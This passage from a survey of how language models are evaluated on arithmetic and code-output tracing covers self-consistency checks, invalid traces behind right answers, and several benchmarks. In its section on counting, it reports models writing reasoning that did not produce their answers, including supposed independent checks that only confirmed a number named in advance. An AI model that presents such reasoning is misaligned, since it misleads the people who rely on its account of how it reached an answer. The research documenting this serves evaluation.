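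H(π̄) − (1/M) Σ H(π⁽ᵐ⁾),

where π̄ is the average of the lists and H is entropy, a measure of how evenly the weight is spread. If every trial gives the same weights, the result is zero. It was 0.035 for the question with the unanimous wrong answer and about 0.001 for the 14-digit one.

That contrast comes from two selected questions. Over the whole arithmetic benchmark, the researchers called a question unreliable unless all five answers were right. Any disagreement therefore makes a question unreliable, so it isn't surprising that disagreement alone had an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.995 for the five models tested. Adding ranking instability raised this score from 0.899 to 0.924 for DeepSeek R1 and changed it by no more than 0.003 for three other models. For the remaining model, Amazon's Nova Premier, the score rose from 0.948 to 0.998, although another table gives the starting score as 0.986.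 The method can detect some errors even when the answers agree, but it still relies on the model's assessment of its own work.

### Where errors remain without tools

The arithmetic benchmark in that paper, Math-Synth, has 993 problems with answers of 1 to 14 digits. Accuracy ranged from 21.7% for Qwen 3 32B to 70.9% for DeepSeek R1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 39.9%, although it scored 88.4% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Being good at mathematics evidently didn't make these 2025 models reliable at long calculations.

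Some of the failures may come from errors in the benchmark. A language model wrote each question along with a Python program, and the researchers used the program's output as the reference answer. Their filters check that the program runs and that the answer has the right number of digits, but not that the program matches the question.

Newer models can carry out very long calculations if each step is simple. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave three 2026 models, without tools, a starting number and a list of amounts to add or subtract. They looked for the list length at which a model's accuracy drops to 50%. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached that point at 276 amounts, while Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra hadn't reached it at 320, the longest list tested. Claude got every list right, and GPT-5.6 Terra got about 5% wrong. These limits are rough, because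 Dai and Fan measured each one only once, and repeated measurements of one model on their main task could differ by 20% to 30%.

In the main task, the model counts the items in a string such as "a, a, a, a". Across 205 models, the median limit was about 50 items and the highest was 627. Newer models don't reliably have higher limits. Over three successive releases of Claude Opus, the limit fell from 622 to 133.

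Counting is much harder than keeping a running total because the items are identical. A model can write each running total beside the update that produced it, but a note that it has reached 40 doesn't show which "a" was the fortieth. Turning on reasoning raised the counting limit in some models and lowered it in others. Across 77 models tested with and without it, the median change was zero, even though the typical model wrote 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on.

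The limit also depends on notation. One model could count up to 89 items separated by commas but only 19 separated by the symbol §. The number of items doesn't depend on the separator, so this is a failure of stability under a valid rewriting, which a test using only commas would have missed.

Past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave 47 wrong counts in one test, and 32 of them were exactly 100 too low. Checking that one more item adds one to the count can't detect this error when both answers share it. For example, a model that reports 260 for a string of 360 items and 261 for a string of 361 passes the check.

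### Right answers with invalid steps

A model can also reach the right answer through steps that don't justify it. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) looks for such cases using iGSM, a program that generates word problems and records which quantities each answer depends on.

In one iGSM problem, a salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 18 organs of one kind and 21 of another. The task is to find the total number of organs in the marsh. To keep numbers small, iGSM does arithmetic modulo 23, replacing each result with its remainder after division by 23. Each manatee therefore has 21 + 18 = 16 organs, and the marsh has 21 × 16 = 14 organs.

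The model writes one equation for each quantity, and a checker compares the equations with the problem. The sequence of equations, or trace, is valid if each step uses only quantities already defined and has the right inputs, the arithmetic is correct, and the last step gives the requested quantity.

Puduppully and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on valid traces for problems with up to 15 operations. They then tested a model on 4,096 new problems at each level of difficulty.

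| Operations | Answers right | Right answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, 750 right answers came with invalid traces. In 366 of these, the fault was visible in the trace itself, usually because the checker couldn't parse an equation. The checker found the fault in the other 384 only by comparing the trace with the problem, and in 377 of those a step used the wrong inputs. It rejected none of the 750 for an arithmetic error. Checking only the arithmetic would therefore have missed more than half of the invalid traces.

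Wrong inputs can give the right answer when two quantities happen to be equal. The salt marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 organs of the second kind, so using one number in place of the other doesn't change the result. Such coincidences are common with only 23 possible values, and a program that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time. With larger numbers, fewer of these mistakes would give the right answer, so the 31.6% probably overstates how often this would happen in ordinary arithmetic.

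The checker does not verify which operation a step uses. In the salt marsh problem, the last step should multiply 21 by 16, which gives 14 modulo 23. Adding them gives 37, which is also 14 modulo 23. A trace that added instead of multiplying would pass every check and end with the right answer.

The researchers also damaged the training traces to see how much their content mattered. When they scrambled roughly the first tenth of the sentences in each trace, the resulting model solved 83.9% of problems with 20 operations, about the same as the original model, although none of its traces was valid. Scrambling 30% cut accuracy to 43.5%, still far above the 18.0% for a model that gave only the answer, so invalid steps can still help a model reach the right answer.

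Traces from unrelated problems did not help. A model trained on them solved 82% of problems with up to 15 operations, while the model without traces solved 88%.

A model that produces a valid trace may have planned less than the trace suggests. The model trained on clean traces usually computed only the quantities it needed, but every training problem asked for the last quantity in the chain. When the researchers kept a 20-operation problem the same but asked about a different quantity, the share of correct solutions with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. Most of the extra steps led towards the quantity that the original question asked for.

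Puduppully and colleagues tested small models on an artificial task and don't claim that the rates apply to leading models. But their result shows that a right answer can become weaker evidence of a valid trace as problems get harder, even when a model has seen only valid traces in training.

### Answers that don't follow from the written reasoning

Dai and Fan found a similar gap in the reasoning that commercial and open models wrote while counting. They collected 697 reasoning traces that ended in a wrong count. In 434 of them (62%), nothing in the trace led to the model's answer.

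In some traces, the model named a number before counting anything, then described several supposedly independent checks that all confirmed it. Agreement among those checks is no evidence that the number is right, because the same model produced all of them after naming the number. In other traces, the model copied out the sequence and counted the copy, which differed from the original or continued past its end. The model also made ordinary slips, such as getting the size of the last group wrong.

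Correct answers could also lack supporting work. Of 80 correct counts beyond a model's usual limit, 30 had no actual counting in the trace. One model stopped its tally at 93, wrote that it had no precise way to check, and settled on 198, which was correct.

A language model helped classify these traces under fixed rules, so the 62% depends partly on its judgement. Some companies show only a summary of the reasoning, which may omit steps from the original. The result therefore covers only the visible reasoning. A tester with the right count can still mark the answer, but can't assume that the visible steps produced it.

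Tests inside six open models also suggest that a model can compute information that doesn't appear in its final answer. A simple statistical readout could estimate the count from the models' early layers. That estimate kept rising with the true count, although less steeply, beyond the point where the models' answers became unreliable.

### Choosing the calculation and knowing the facts

Most practical questions involving numbers require more than calculation. "What is 47 × 36?" tests multiplication and little else, if the parser works and the model can't run code. "How many books are there on 47 shelves that hold 36 each?" has the same answer, but the model also has to choose multiplication. If it answers 83, it has added correctly when it should have multiplied.

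The answer to "How many inches are there in 47 yards?" is also 1692, but getting it requires the fact that a yard has 36 inches. A model that uses 12, the number of inches in a foot, will answer 564. If it makes the same mistake for 94 yards, it will answer 1128. Both multiplications are correct, and the second answer is double the first, as it should be.

Asking all three questions helps to locate an error. If a model gets the first two right and answers 564 to the third, it probably has the fact wrong. If it answers 1452 to all three, the error is more likely in the calculation. A model's score on bare multiplication doesn't show whether it would have chosen the right calculation or known the facts it needed. Most of the mistakes on Ran and colleagues' atmospheric problems, for example, probably came from setting up the calculation.

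## What predicting code output can validate

Code-output tracing means predicting what a program does on a given input without running it. The program specifies each step, so the tester can run it to get the correct final answer and the correct value at every step. A multiplication such as 17 × 24 can be worked out correctly in several ways, so the tester can't require a particular set of steps.

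### One function and four questions

The Python function below takes a list of whole numbers and keeps a running total. It adds the index (position in the list) of each odd number and subtracts each even number.

```
1  def f(items):
2      total = 0
3      for i, x in enumerate(items):
4          if x % 2 == 1:
5              total += i
6          else:
7              total -= x
8      return total
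```

Python counts positions from 0, so on [3, 4, 5] the total is 0 after the first number, −4 after the second and −2 after the third, and the function returns −2.

Suppose a model treats enumerate, the built-in function that numbers the items, as starting at 1. It gets totals of 1, −3 and 0 and answers 0. A tester can ask about this run in four ways.

| Question about f([3, 4, 5]) | Execution | Model |
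|---|---|---|
| What does the function return? | −2 | 0 |
| Does line 7 run? | yes | yes |
| Which line runs after line 4 when x is 4? | 7 | 7 |
| What is total after the first number? | 0 | 1 |

The model gets the middle two right because the choice between lines 5 and 7 depends on x, and the model is wrong only about i. A test that checked only which lines the model predicts will run would miss the mistake.

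Many self-consistency checks would miss it too. The model gives 0 every time, even if the tester renames the variables. Putting a 0 at the front of the list should raise the answer by 2, because it moves both odd numbers along one place. The model's answer does rise by 2, from 0 to 2, but the right answer rises from −2 to 0.

### Finding the first wrong step

A tracer is software that runs a program and records each line as it executes, along with the values of the variables. Comparing its record with the model's trace shows where the two first differ.

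| Number | i, from execution | total, from execution | total, from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | −4 | −3 |
| 5 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

They differ from the first number onwards. The second total is also wrong, but the model made no new mistake there, since it correctly subtracted 4 from the wrong number. To find out whether a later step contains a mistake of its own, the tester can give the model the right total so far, −4, and ask for the next one. This model would add 3 instead of 2 and answer −1, making the same error again. The first wrong state can also guide training. In *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) give a model no reward for any step after that state.

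A model can also predict the right output while getting the program's states wrong. On [2, 4] the function never uses i, so the model correctly predicts −6 even though it tracks i incorrectly, as 1 and then 2. Asking the model for the value of i can reveal this error.

Recording states takes some care, because the tester usually has to alter the program to make it stop or print a variable. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, checked that their altered programs still produced the original output, and dropped two programs whose output changed from run to run. A later audit still found that they had misidentified the stopping point in seven cases, and they had to collect 69 answers again.

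### CRUXEval and REval

*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) made output prediction a standard test. It has 800 Python functions that a language model wrote, each 3 to 13 lines long with one input and its output. The model being tested has two tasks, predicting a function's output from its input and finding an input that produces a given output. The CRUXEval website lists GPT-4 at 63% on outputs and 67% on inputs, and the paper reports 81% and 75% when GPT-4 reasoned step by step first.

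Together, the two tasks test whether a model's answers agree with each other, but a model can pass with wrong answers. The model that counts from 1 could propose [3, 4, 5] as an input that makes f return 0, then predict 0 for [3, 4, 5]. Running the function shows that both answers are wrong.

CRUXEval doesn't cover what happens between input and output. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM*, added the other three questions in the REval benchmark. They took programs from two existing collections, recorded each run with a tracer, and tested 15 models on 3,152 problems.

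| Question | Average of 15 models (%) | GPT-4-Turbo (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Does this line run? | 61.0 | 88.4 |
| What are this variable's value and type? | 35.6 | 71.4 |
| Which line runs next? | 19.4 | 57.7 |
| What is the output? | 61.8 | 82.6 |

REval also has a score for incremental consistency. The researchers reasoned that each question needs the knowledge behind the one before it, so a model that fails one shouldn't get a later one right. With the questions in the order above, the points for a problem are:

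| Results on the four questions | Points |
|---|---|
| right, right, right, right | 1 |
| right, right, right, wrong | 1/2 |
| right, right, wrong, wrong | 1/4 |
| right, wrong, wrong, wrong | 1/8 |
| anything else | 0 |

The incremental consistency score is 100 times the average. GPT-4-Turbo scored 42.5, and the average over all models was 10.3.

Low scores here don't necessarily mean that a model contradicts itself. When x is 3 in the example, the model that counts from 1 correctly predicts that line 5 runs, gets the new total wrong, correctly predicts that the program returns to line 3, and gets the output wrong. It earns no points, although all four answers are consistent with counting from 1. A model that gets all four questions wrong also earns nothing, even if its answers are consistent with each other. The results also don't match the assumed order of difficulty, because the models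 predicted the output much more accurately than the next line.

The score reflects more than the four accuracies. If GPT-4-Turbo's results on the four questions were independent, its accuracies would produce a score of about 35, but it scored 42.5. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the same calculation gives about 15, but the actual score was 20.6. This suggests that each model's right answers tended to fall on the same problems. That fits the researchers' reasoning, but it would also happen if some programs were easier than others.

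A trace is coherent if each step follows from the last, whether or not the values are true. The totals 1, −3 and 0 are coherent in this sense. The totals 0, −4 and −2 are all correct, but following them with a final answer of 0 makes the trace incoherent. A tester needs the tracer's record to check the values, but not to check coherence. *Assessing Coherency and Consistency of Code Execution Reasoning by Large Language Models* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses both properties. Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues (2026), in *The Path Not Taken*, say it tests whether a model's reasoning stays consistent across several inputs, but object that it treats each input's route through the program separately.

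### Right outputs with wrong states

In *CoRE*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how often models predict a program's output correctly but get its intermediate states wrong. They used 60 programming problems with 255 working solutions that seven language models had written in different ways. Models also wrote 243 questions about values partway through a run, based on recorded traces, and experts checked the questions.

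A model passed a problem only if it predicted the correct output for every solution and every test input. Answering directly, GPT-5 passed 84.6% of the problems but answered only 19.0% of the questions about states correctly. When it reasoned step by step, the figures were 87.9% and 64.9%. Gao and colleagues call this pattern superficial execution.

Their combined score shows that on the problems where GPT-5 reasoned step by step and got every output right, it answered about 63% of the state questions correctly, slightly less than its 65% overall. Perfect outputs therefore did not indicate higher accuracy on the state questions.

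The state questions may be partly to blame. With step-by-step reasoning, seven of the eight models scored between 63% and 68% on them, although the same seven ranged from 34% to 88% on outputs. Such different models would be less likely to score so similarly if every question had clear wording and a correct reference answer. GPT-5's 19.0% also looks odd because DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 68.0% under the same direct prompting, despite being much worse at outputs. GPT-5 may have been able to follow the program but answered carelessly when it couldn't write out its reasoning. The published percentages also fit a total of 91 problems, not 60.

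### Longer runs and larger programs

The functions in CRUXEval are short enough that strong models now get most of them right. Chen, Bucur and colleagues therefore built 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to programming contests. In each case, the model predicts the program's output on two inputs, one that makes it run briefly and one that makes it run longer. In two further questions, the model predicts the values of several variables during the longer run, first partway through a loop and then just after the loop ends.

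In one case the program reads a string of zeros and ones. The short input has five characters, while the long one repeats "01" 501 times and produces the output 251502. The models couldn't run code or use any other tools. The table counts missing replies as wrong.

| Model | Output, short run (%) | Output, long run (%) | State inside loop (%) | State after loop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
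| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2 | 32.5 | 7.5 | 11.8 |

The top four models have fairly close scores in the first column, but their scores on states range from 66% to 15%.

The longer input made the programs harder to predict. Of 2,397 comparisons of a model's two answers about the same Python program, 528 had a correct answer only for the shorter input and 147 only for the longer one. But the longer input also changed the numbers the program handled, the branches it took and the length of the answer, so the researchers don't attribute the whole drop to the number of steps.

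Lower scores on states also don't prove that a model guessed the right output. In the case with the 1,002-character string, the state after the loop consists of three variables, one of which holds the output, 251502. A model has to get all three right to earn credit, so predicting the state is harder than predicting the output, even for a model that traces every step.

A right answer on a long run doesn't prove step-by-step tracing either. Given a list of a thousand 3s, the function f returns 0 + 1 + … + 999. A model can get 499,500 from the formula for such sums without following the loop. Chen, Bucur and colleagues say they can't tell from their accuracy figures whether a model simulated the updates, found a formula or recognised a familiar algorithm. They also kept only one answer to each question, so their results don't show whether a model would repeat its mistakes.

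Every model did poorly on some programs. Thirty of the cases run the same routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, on different inputs. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 6 of the 120 questions about this routine, none of them about states, and no other setting answered any correctly.

*Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (2026) tests models on whole software projects rather than single programs. Its 480 questions cover 12 real Python projects, and the reference answers come from recordings of the projects' test runs. The best model scored 37%. Models did better on behaviour within one function, such as simple loops, and worse when they had to follow data or calls between functions or combine results across many tests.

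### Changing the input to change the path

Hasanov and colleagues ask a model to list the lines that run on a given input, then to change the input so that the program reaches a part it had skipped. Changing [3, 5] to [3, 4], for instance, would make the function f run line 7, which it had skipped. The tester needs no answer key for the second task, because running the program on the changed input shows whether it reaches the right line.

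The model that counts from 1 gets both of these right, for the same reason as before. The pair tests whether a model understands the program's branches, but it can miss errors in values that don't affect which branch runs.

The benchmark, DexBench, has 445 such pairs, and the researchers tested 13 models on it. With one attempt per task, Claude Sonnet 4 got both tasks in a pair right more often than any other model, for programs from every source.

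| Source of the programs | Lines that run (%) | Changed input (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval | 91.9 | 94.3 | 87.6 |
| HumanEval | 83.0 | 84.0 | 69.0 |
| PythonSaga | 59.6 | 91.5 | 55.3 |

A tester learns little from the joint score that the separate scores don't already show, although it is harder to achieve and Hasanov and colleagues argue that it is a better guide to whether a model understands a program. If success on one task had no bearing on success on the other, Claude would have got both right about 87%, 70% and 55% of the time, which is almost exactly what happened.

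The researchers also read the reasoning behind the failures. On several programs that handle text, Claude Sonnet 4 listed the right lines but proposed an input that didn't work, in some cases because it misunderstood how Python's splitlines() differs from split(). A model with a false belief about a built-in function, such as that enumerate starts at 1, is likely to repeat the mistake wherever the function appears.

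### Rewriting a program without changing its behaviour

A tester can check self-consistency in arithmetic by rewording the question, and in code by rewriting the program without changing what it does. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) did the latter by renaming variables, swapping the branches of an "if" statement and unrolling loops (writing out each repetition in full). Even leading commercial models changed their predictions, and some correct predictions rested on faulty reasoning. Models also predicted some outputs correctly only after a rewrite.

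Whether a rewrite exposes a mistake depends on what the model misunderstands. The function f returns −2 for [3, 4, 5] under all of the following.

| Rewrite of f | Answer from the model that counts from 1 |
|---|---|
| Rename total and i | 0 |
| Swap the branches and test for even numbers first | 0 |
| Replace enumerate with a counter that the code sets to 0 | −2 |

The third rewrite puts the starting number into the code, so the model no longer has to recall it. The model's answers to the two versions now contradict each other, and running either version shows which answer is right.

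A rewrite is a fair test only if it behaves the same as the original program, and that can depend on the input. Unrolling the loop for three numbers gives a program that works only for lists of three. Copying the test on line 4 into C++ changes the result for negative numbers, since −3 % 2 is 1 in Python but −1 in C++. For [−3], the function returns 0 in Python, but a literal C++ translation returns 3. A model that predicts 0 for the Python program and 3 for the C++ one is correct both times, so it hasn't contradicted itself.

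Rewrites can also change a program's intermediate states without changing its output. After unrolling a loop, a question about line 5 may refer to a different step, and a question about a renamed variable must use the new name. The tester can avoid mismatches by running each version on the exact input in the question. This proves only that the outputs agree on that input, which is enough if the tester asks about no other input.

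Differences between rewrites also need a baseline, since some come from random errors. In Gao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning predicted 96.8% of the individual solutions correctly, but it got every solution right on only 87.9% of the problems. With an average of 4.3 solutions per problem, independent errors at that rate would by themselves lower the second figure to about 87%. Gao and colleagues interpret such gaps as a sign that models struggle with unfamiliar ways of writing the same program, but their better evidence is that models typically did best on code written by their own model family, which random errors wouldn't explain.

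### Models that test their own code

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Coding Triangle*, asked models to explain in words 200 problems from the programming contest site AtCoder, write a program to solve each one, and create tests for such programs. Comparing a model's three answers to a problem shows whether they are consistent, and comparing them with the official solution and tests shows whether they are correct. The models included DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason at length.

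A test for a program consists of an input and the output it should produce. Most of the pairs the models wrote were wrong, so the researchers kept only the models' inputs and ran the official solution to get the outputs. Without that step, a model could make the same mistake in both its function and its test. If it wrote a function that counts from 1 where the problem counts from 0, it might also write a test that expects 0 for [3, 4, 5], and its function would pass.

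A set of tests counted as good if it rejected every incorrect human program that the official tests reject. Good explanations and working programs tended to occur together, but the ability to write good tests followed a different pattern and didn't fall steadily as problems got harder. Showing a model a correct program noticeably improved its tests, while showing it an expert's explanation did not.

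The models' own explanations didn't help much with writing programs either, but experts' explanations did. Flawed explanations sometimes made the programs worse, so a model that faithfully follows its own explanation can carry the explanation's errors into the code.

The programs that failed also tended to fail in similar ways. The researchers recorded which official tests each one passed, then compared these records on a scale where 1 means identical. Most pairs of model-written programs scored above 0.8, and programs from the same model were even more alike. Human mistakes were much more varied. Agreement on a test among several programs from one model is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among several programs from different people, although mixing models made the mistakes more varied.

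When DeepSeek-V3 judged whether its own programs were correct, it did better on the hardest problems than on those of medium difficulty. Zhang, Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that it can recognise its own mistakes. But most of its programs for the hardest problems were wrong, so a model that judged its programs wrong whenever a problem was difficult would also score well there. A better test would use equal numbers of right and wrong programs at each level of difficulty.

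### What a correct trace leaves open

Tracing tests whether a model can follow a program as written. It doesn't show whether the program does what its author wanted. Suppose f's author meant to number the items from 1. Then f has a bug, and the desired result for [3, 4, 5] is 0, which is the mistaken model's answer. The right answer to the tracing question is still −2. Executing the code can't reveal the author's intention, and a test suite covers only part of it.

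Following a program and writing one are also different skills. Gu and colleagues found that many models with high scores for writing code on HumanEval did no better than other models on CRUXEval. Chen, Bucur and colleagues cite an experiment in which Meta added recorded Python runs to a small model's training. This raised the model's CRUXEval output score from 44.6% to 73.9%, but after further training it fixed 18.4% of real software problems, compared with 18.6% without the recordings.

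It is harder still to establish whether a written trace produced the answer that follows it. In *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected 3,376 reasoning traces from two DeepSeek models on four kinds of coding task, one of them output prediction. Language models judged whether the traces were valid, with people judging doubtful cases, and 924 were found invalid. The researchers treat the patterns they found as regularities in the text, not as direct evidence of how the model works internally.

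A tracer can check the values in a written trace more reliably than a judge can, but even if every value is right, the model may have reached its answer without using the trace. One way to investigate is to change a value and let the model continue. If the trace for [3, 4, 5] gives the total after the second number as −10 instead of −4, a model that relies on it should finish with −8. If the model still answers −2, it either didn't use the written value or noticed the change and recalculated the total.

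## Whether results on arithmetic and code carry over

Suppose a tester asks a model 1,000 multiplication problems twice each and finds that the answers it repeats are almost always right. The tester might then trust the model's repeated answers about medicine or history, which take much more work to check. This inference assumes that if consistency indicates correctness on computed tasks, it also does so elsewhere.

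By Bayes' rule, the chance that a repeated answer is right depends on how often the model is right, how often it repeats right answers, and how often it repeats wrong ones. The multiplication result carries over only if these rates are similar on the new task, and whether they are similar depends on four conditions.

| Condition | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The model's errors are shared to a similar degree | The model has a misconception about a drug and repeats it in every answer |
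| Wrong answers are about as unlikely to match by chance | The questions are yes-or-no, so any two wrong answers match |
| The consistency relations are equally valid | A paraphrase changes what the question means |
| The task draws on the same abilities | The model multiplies well but doesn't know the relevant facts |

### Two labels and 10,000 numbers

How often wrong answers match by chance depends on the answer space, the set of answers a question allows. Suppose each of a model's answers is right with probability q, independently of the others, and the k possible wrong answers are all equally likely. Two answers to the same question then agree with probability

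q² + (1 − q)² / k,

and the share of agreeing pairs that are right is q² divided by that sum. A tester who knows only the agreement rate can work backwards to q.

| Pairs that agree | Possible answers | Accuracy (q) | Agreeing pairs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 4 | 68% | 93% |
| 50% | 10,000 | 71% | over 99.99% |
| 68% | 2 | 80% or 20% | 94% or 6% |
| 68% | 4 | 82% | 98% |
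| 68% | 10,000 | 82% | over 99.99% |

When half the pairs of answers agree, the model is doing no better than chance on yes-or-no questions, but almost every agreeing pair is right if the answer could be any of 10,000 numbers. At 68% agreement on yes-or-no questions, the model could be right either 20% or 80% of the time, because both accuracies produce the same rate of agreement.

A large answer space stops helping if the wrong answers cluster. If sⱼ is the share of wrong answers that take the value j, the 1/k in the formula becomes Σ sⱼ². Suppose 60% of a model's wrong answers to a multiplication are the same number, produced by a dropped carry, and the rest are scattered over thousands of values. The sum is then about 0.36, slightly more than the 1/3 for a four-option question with evenly spread errors.

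Voting across samples also works better when the wrong answers differ from one another. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) points out that a right answer can win with only 20% of the samples if the wrong ones all differ, but needs more than half if only two answers are possible.

### How much wrong answers cluster

Ding's audit of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models allows a rough comparison, because the same models answered four-option science questions (GPQA) and competition problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 (AIME). The rank correlation between agreement and correctness was higher on AIME in all six test conditions, three of which had GPT-4.1 mini answer directly. It ranged from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME and from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA. The higher correlation on AIME fits the calculation, but the two sets also differ in subject and difficulty. GPT-4.1's majority answer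 was right on 17% of the AIME problems and 48% of the GPQA questions.

The calculation also predicts that strong agreement on a wrong AIME answer should be rare, but it was more common than predicted. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Ding's data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. They took the cases where a majority of 50 samples gave the same wrong answer, and simulated how much agreement there would have been if the wrong samples had been spread evenly across answers. For AIME, they used only as many answers as a typical set of samples contained, roughly 9 to 20. Even so, the simulation produced only 34% to 44% of the agreement in the real data. On GPQA, it produced 43% to 55%.

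A second simulation gave each question its own popular wrong answers, which the researchers estimated from other sets of samples on the same question. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. Part of the remaining gap may come from the prompts, since each of Ding's students wrote their own, and different prompts may make different mistakes more likely. When Zhang and colleagues sampled five open models with a fixed procedure, the second simulation reproduced essentially all the agreement on both benchmarks.

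Wrong answers therefore agree largely because a given question makes some mistakes much more likely than others. A tester can't work out from the number of possible answers how often a model will repeat its errors, and has to measure the rate on the kind of questions they care about.

Without that measurement, majority voting can lower accuracy. On grade-school maths problems, Wang and colleagues raised a model's accuracy by 18 points by taking the majority answer. But *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that for small models on hard science questions, a vote over 64 samples did worse than a single sample on most of the problems. If a model's most likely answer is wrong, taking more samples makes that answer more likely to win the vote. Agreement among a few samples didn't predict which problems would benefit from voting.

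### Relations outside arithmetic

Doubling a factor always doubles the product, but few relations between ordinary questions are as reliable. A paraphrase can change a question's correct answer without the change being obvious. Wu and colleagues note that a rewording can keep most of the original words but change the meaning by swapping two of them.

Some questions, like the number sequences Bartsch and colleagues used, also have more than one right answer, so a model can change its answer without making a mistake. A tester who has worked only with multiplication, where each problem has one right answer, can easily forget to allow for this possibility.

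Comparing the answers is harder too. A script can check whether two numbers are equal, but deciding whether two sentences state the same fact usually takes another language model. Wu and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for tens of millions of such comparisons. Any mistakes it makes can create false contradictions or hide real ones.

### The same check on different subjects

*Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested agreement as a confidence score on nine datasets covering maths word problems, questions that combine several facts, planning, and working out how people in a story are related. The best of the eleven models tested was GPT-4, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers drew 40 samples for each question and calculated confidence in three ways: the share of samples that gave the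 most common answer, the entropy of the answers, and the gap between the shares of the two most common answers.

The majority share and the gap between the two most common answers can differ considerably. If half the samples give one answer and 49% give another, the majority share is 50% and the gap is one point. If the other half is instead spread evenly over nine answers, the majority share is still 50%, but the gap is about 44 points.

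Lyu and colleagues evaluated each measure by its Brier score, which is the measure's average squared distance from the truth, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and always stating 50% confidence gives a score of 0.25.

| Model | Majority share | Best alternative tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.154 |
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.179 |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.154 | 0.252 |
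| LLaMA-7B | 0.232 | 0.474 |

The alternatives included the model's stated confidence and the probability it gave to its own output. These scores are averages over all four kinds of task, but consistency also did better for most models on most of the individual tasks, which is evidence that the method carries over. The exceptions were in planning and family relations, where the best consistency measure was often statistically no better than the best alternative. The best consistency measure also varied by task. Most open models did best overall with the majority share, but entropy worked better for every model on family relations. Planning and family relations had only one dataset each, compared with four for maths, and Lyu and colleagues warn that their advice may not apply more widely.

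Wu and colleagues provide newer evidence from a check that adds an irrelevant sentence to the question. They sample 30 answers to the plain question and 30 with added sentences, then compute

C3 = 1 − D(P, P′),

where P and P′ are the two distributions of answers and D is a distance between 0 and 1. They averaged the results over 16 models on six benchmarks. The last column gives the average gap between the agreement score for a repeated question and the models' actual accuracy.

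| Questions | AUROC, sentence added | AUROC, question repeated | Gap, question repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems (SVAMP) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.142 |
| Long factual texts (FActScore) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.225 |
| Writing programs (HumanEval) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.131 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.393 |
| Common sense, multiple choice | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.224 |
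| Statistics, multiple choice | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.382 |

Both checks worked well on arithmetic, code and facts, so they don't depend on the answers being computable. They did worst on high-school statistics, which is closer to arithmetic than any other subject in the table. The two lowest scores were on the two multiple-choice sets, which suggests that the form of the answer matters more than the subject. But there are only six benchmarks, and they also differ in difficulty, so they can't settle this. Wu and colleagues also found a cluster of statistics questions on which the models gave stable wrong answers.

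The formula itself may put multiple choice at a disadvantage. A model that guesses at random among four options, with and without the added sentence, produces two similar distributions and gets a high score. If it guesses among thousands of numbers, the two sets of 30 answers barely overlap and the score is low.

The same agreement score can correspond to a different accuracy on a new subject, even when AUROC is still good. For the repeated question, AUROC fell only from 0.861 on arithmetic to 0.792 on short factual questions, but the gap between agreement and accuracy nearly tripled. Agreement still helped to rank the factual answers, but a tester who used the arithmetic threshold to accept them could accept far more errors than expected.

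### Signals of truth inside a model

It is hard to tell from a model's answers whether two tasks draw on the same abilities. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) looked at the model's internal activity instead. A model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. These lists can be treated as points in a space, and earlier researchers had found that true and false statements tend to separate along one direction in it, which they called a truth direction.

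To find it, the researchers train a simple classifier, or probe, on statements they have marked true or false. If h is the list of numbers after subtracting the average, the probe estimates the probability that the statement is true as

σ(w · h),

where w is the truth direction and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If truth had the same direction everywhere, a probe trained on simple sums would work on any other statement.

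The statements were divided into levels of difficulty. The arithmetic statements had one, two or three operations, as in 37 + 15 = 52 or (37 + 15) − 4 = 48, and the false ones were off by at most ten. The factual statements were about which country a city is in, or how many cities in a list are in a given country. The main results are for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

| Training statements | Test statements | AUROC |
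|---|---|---|
| Sums with one operation | Simple facts about cities | 0.96 |
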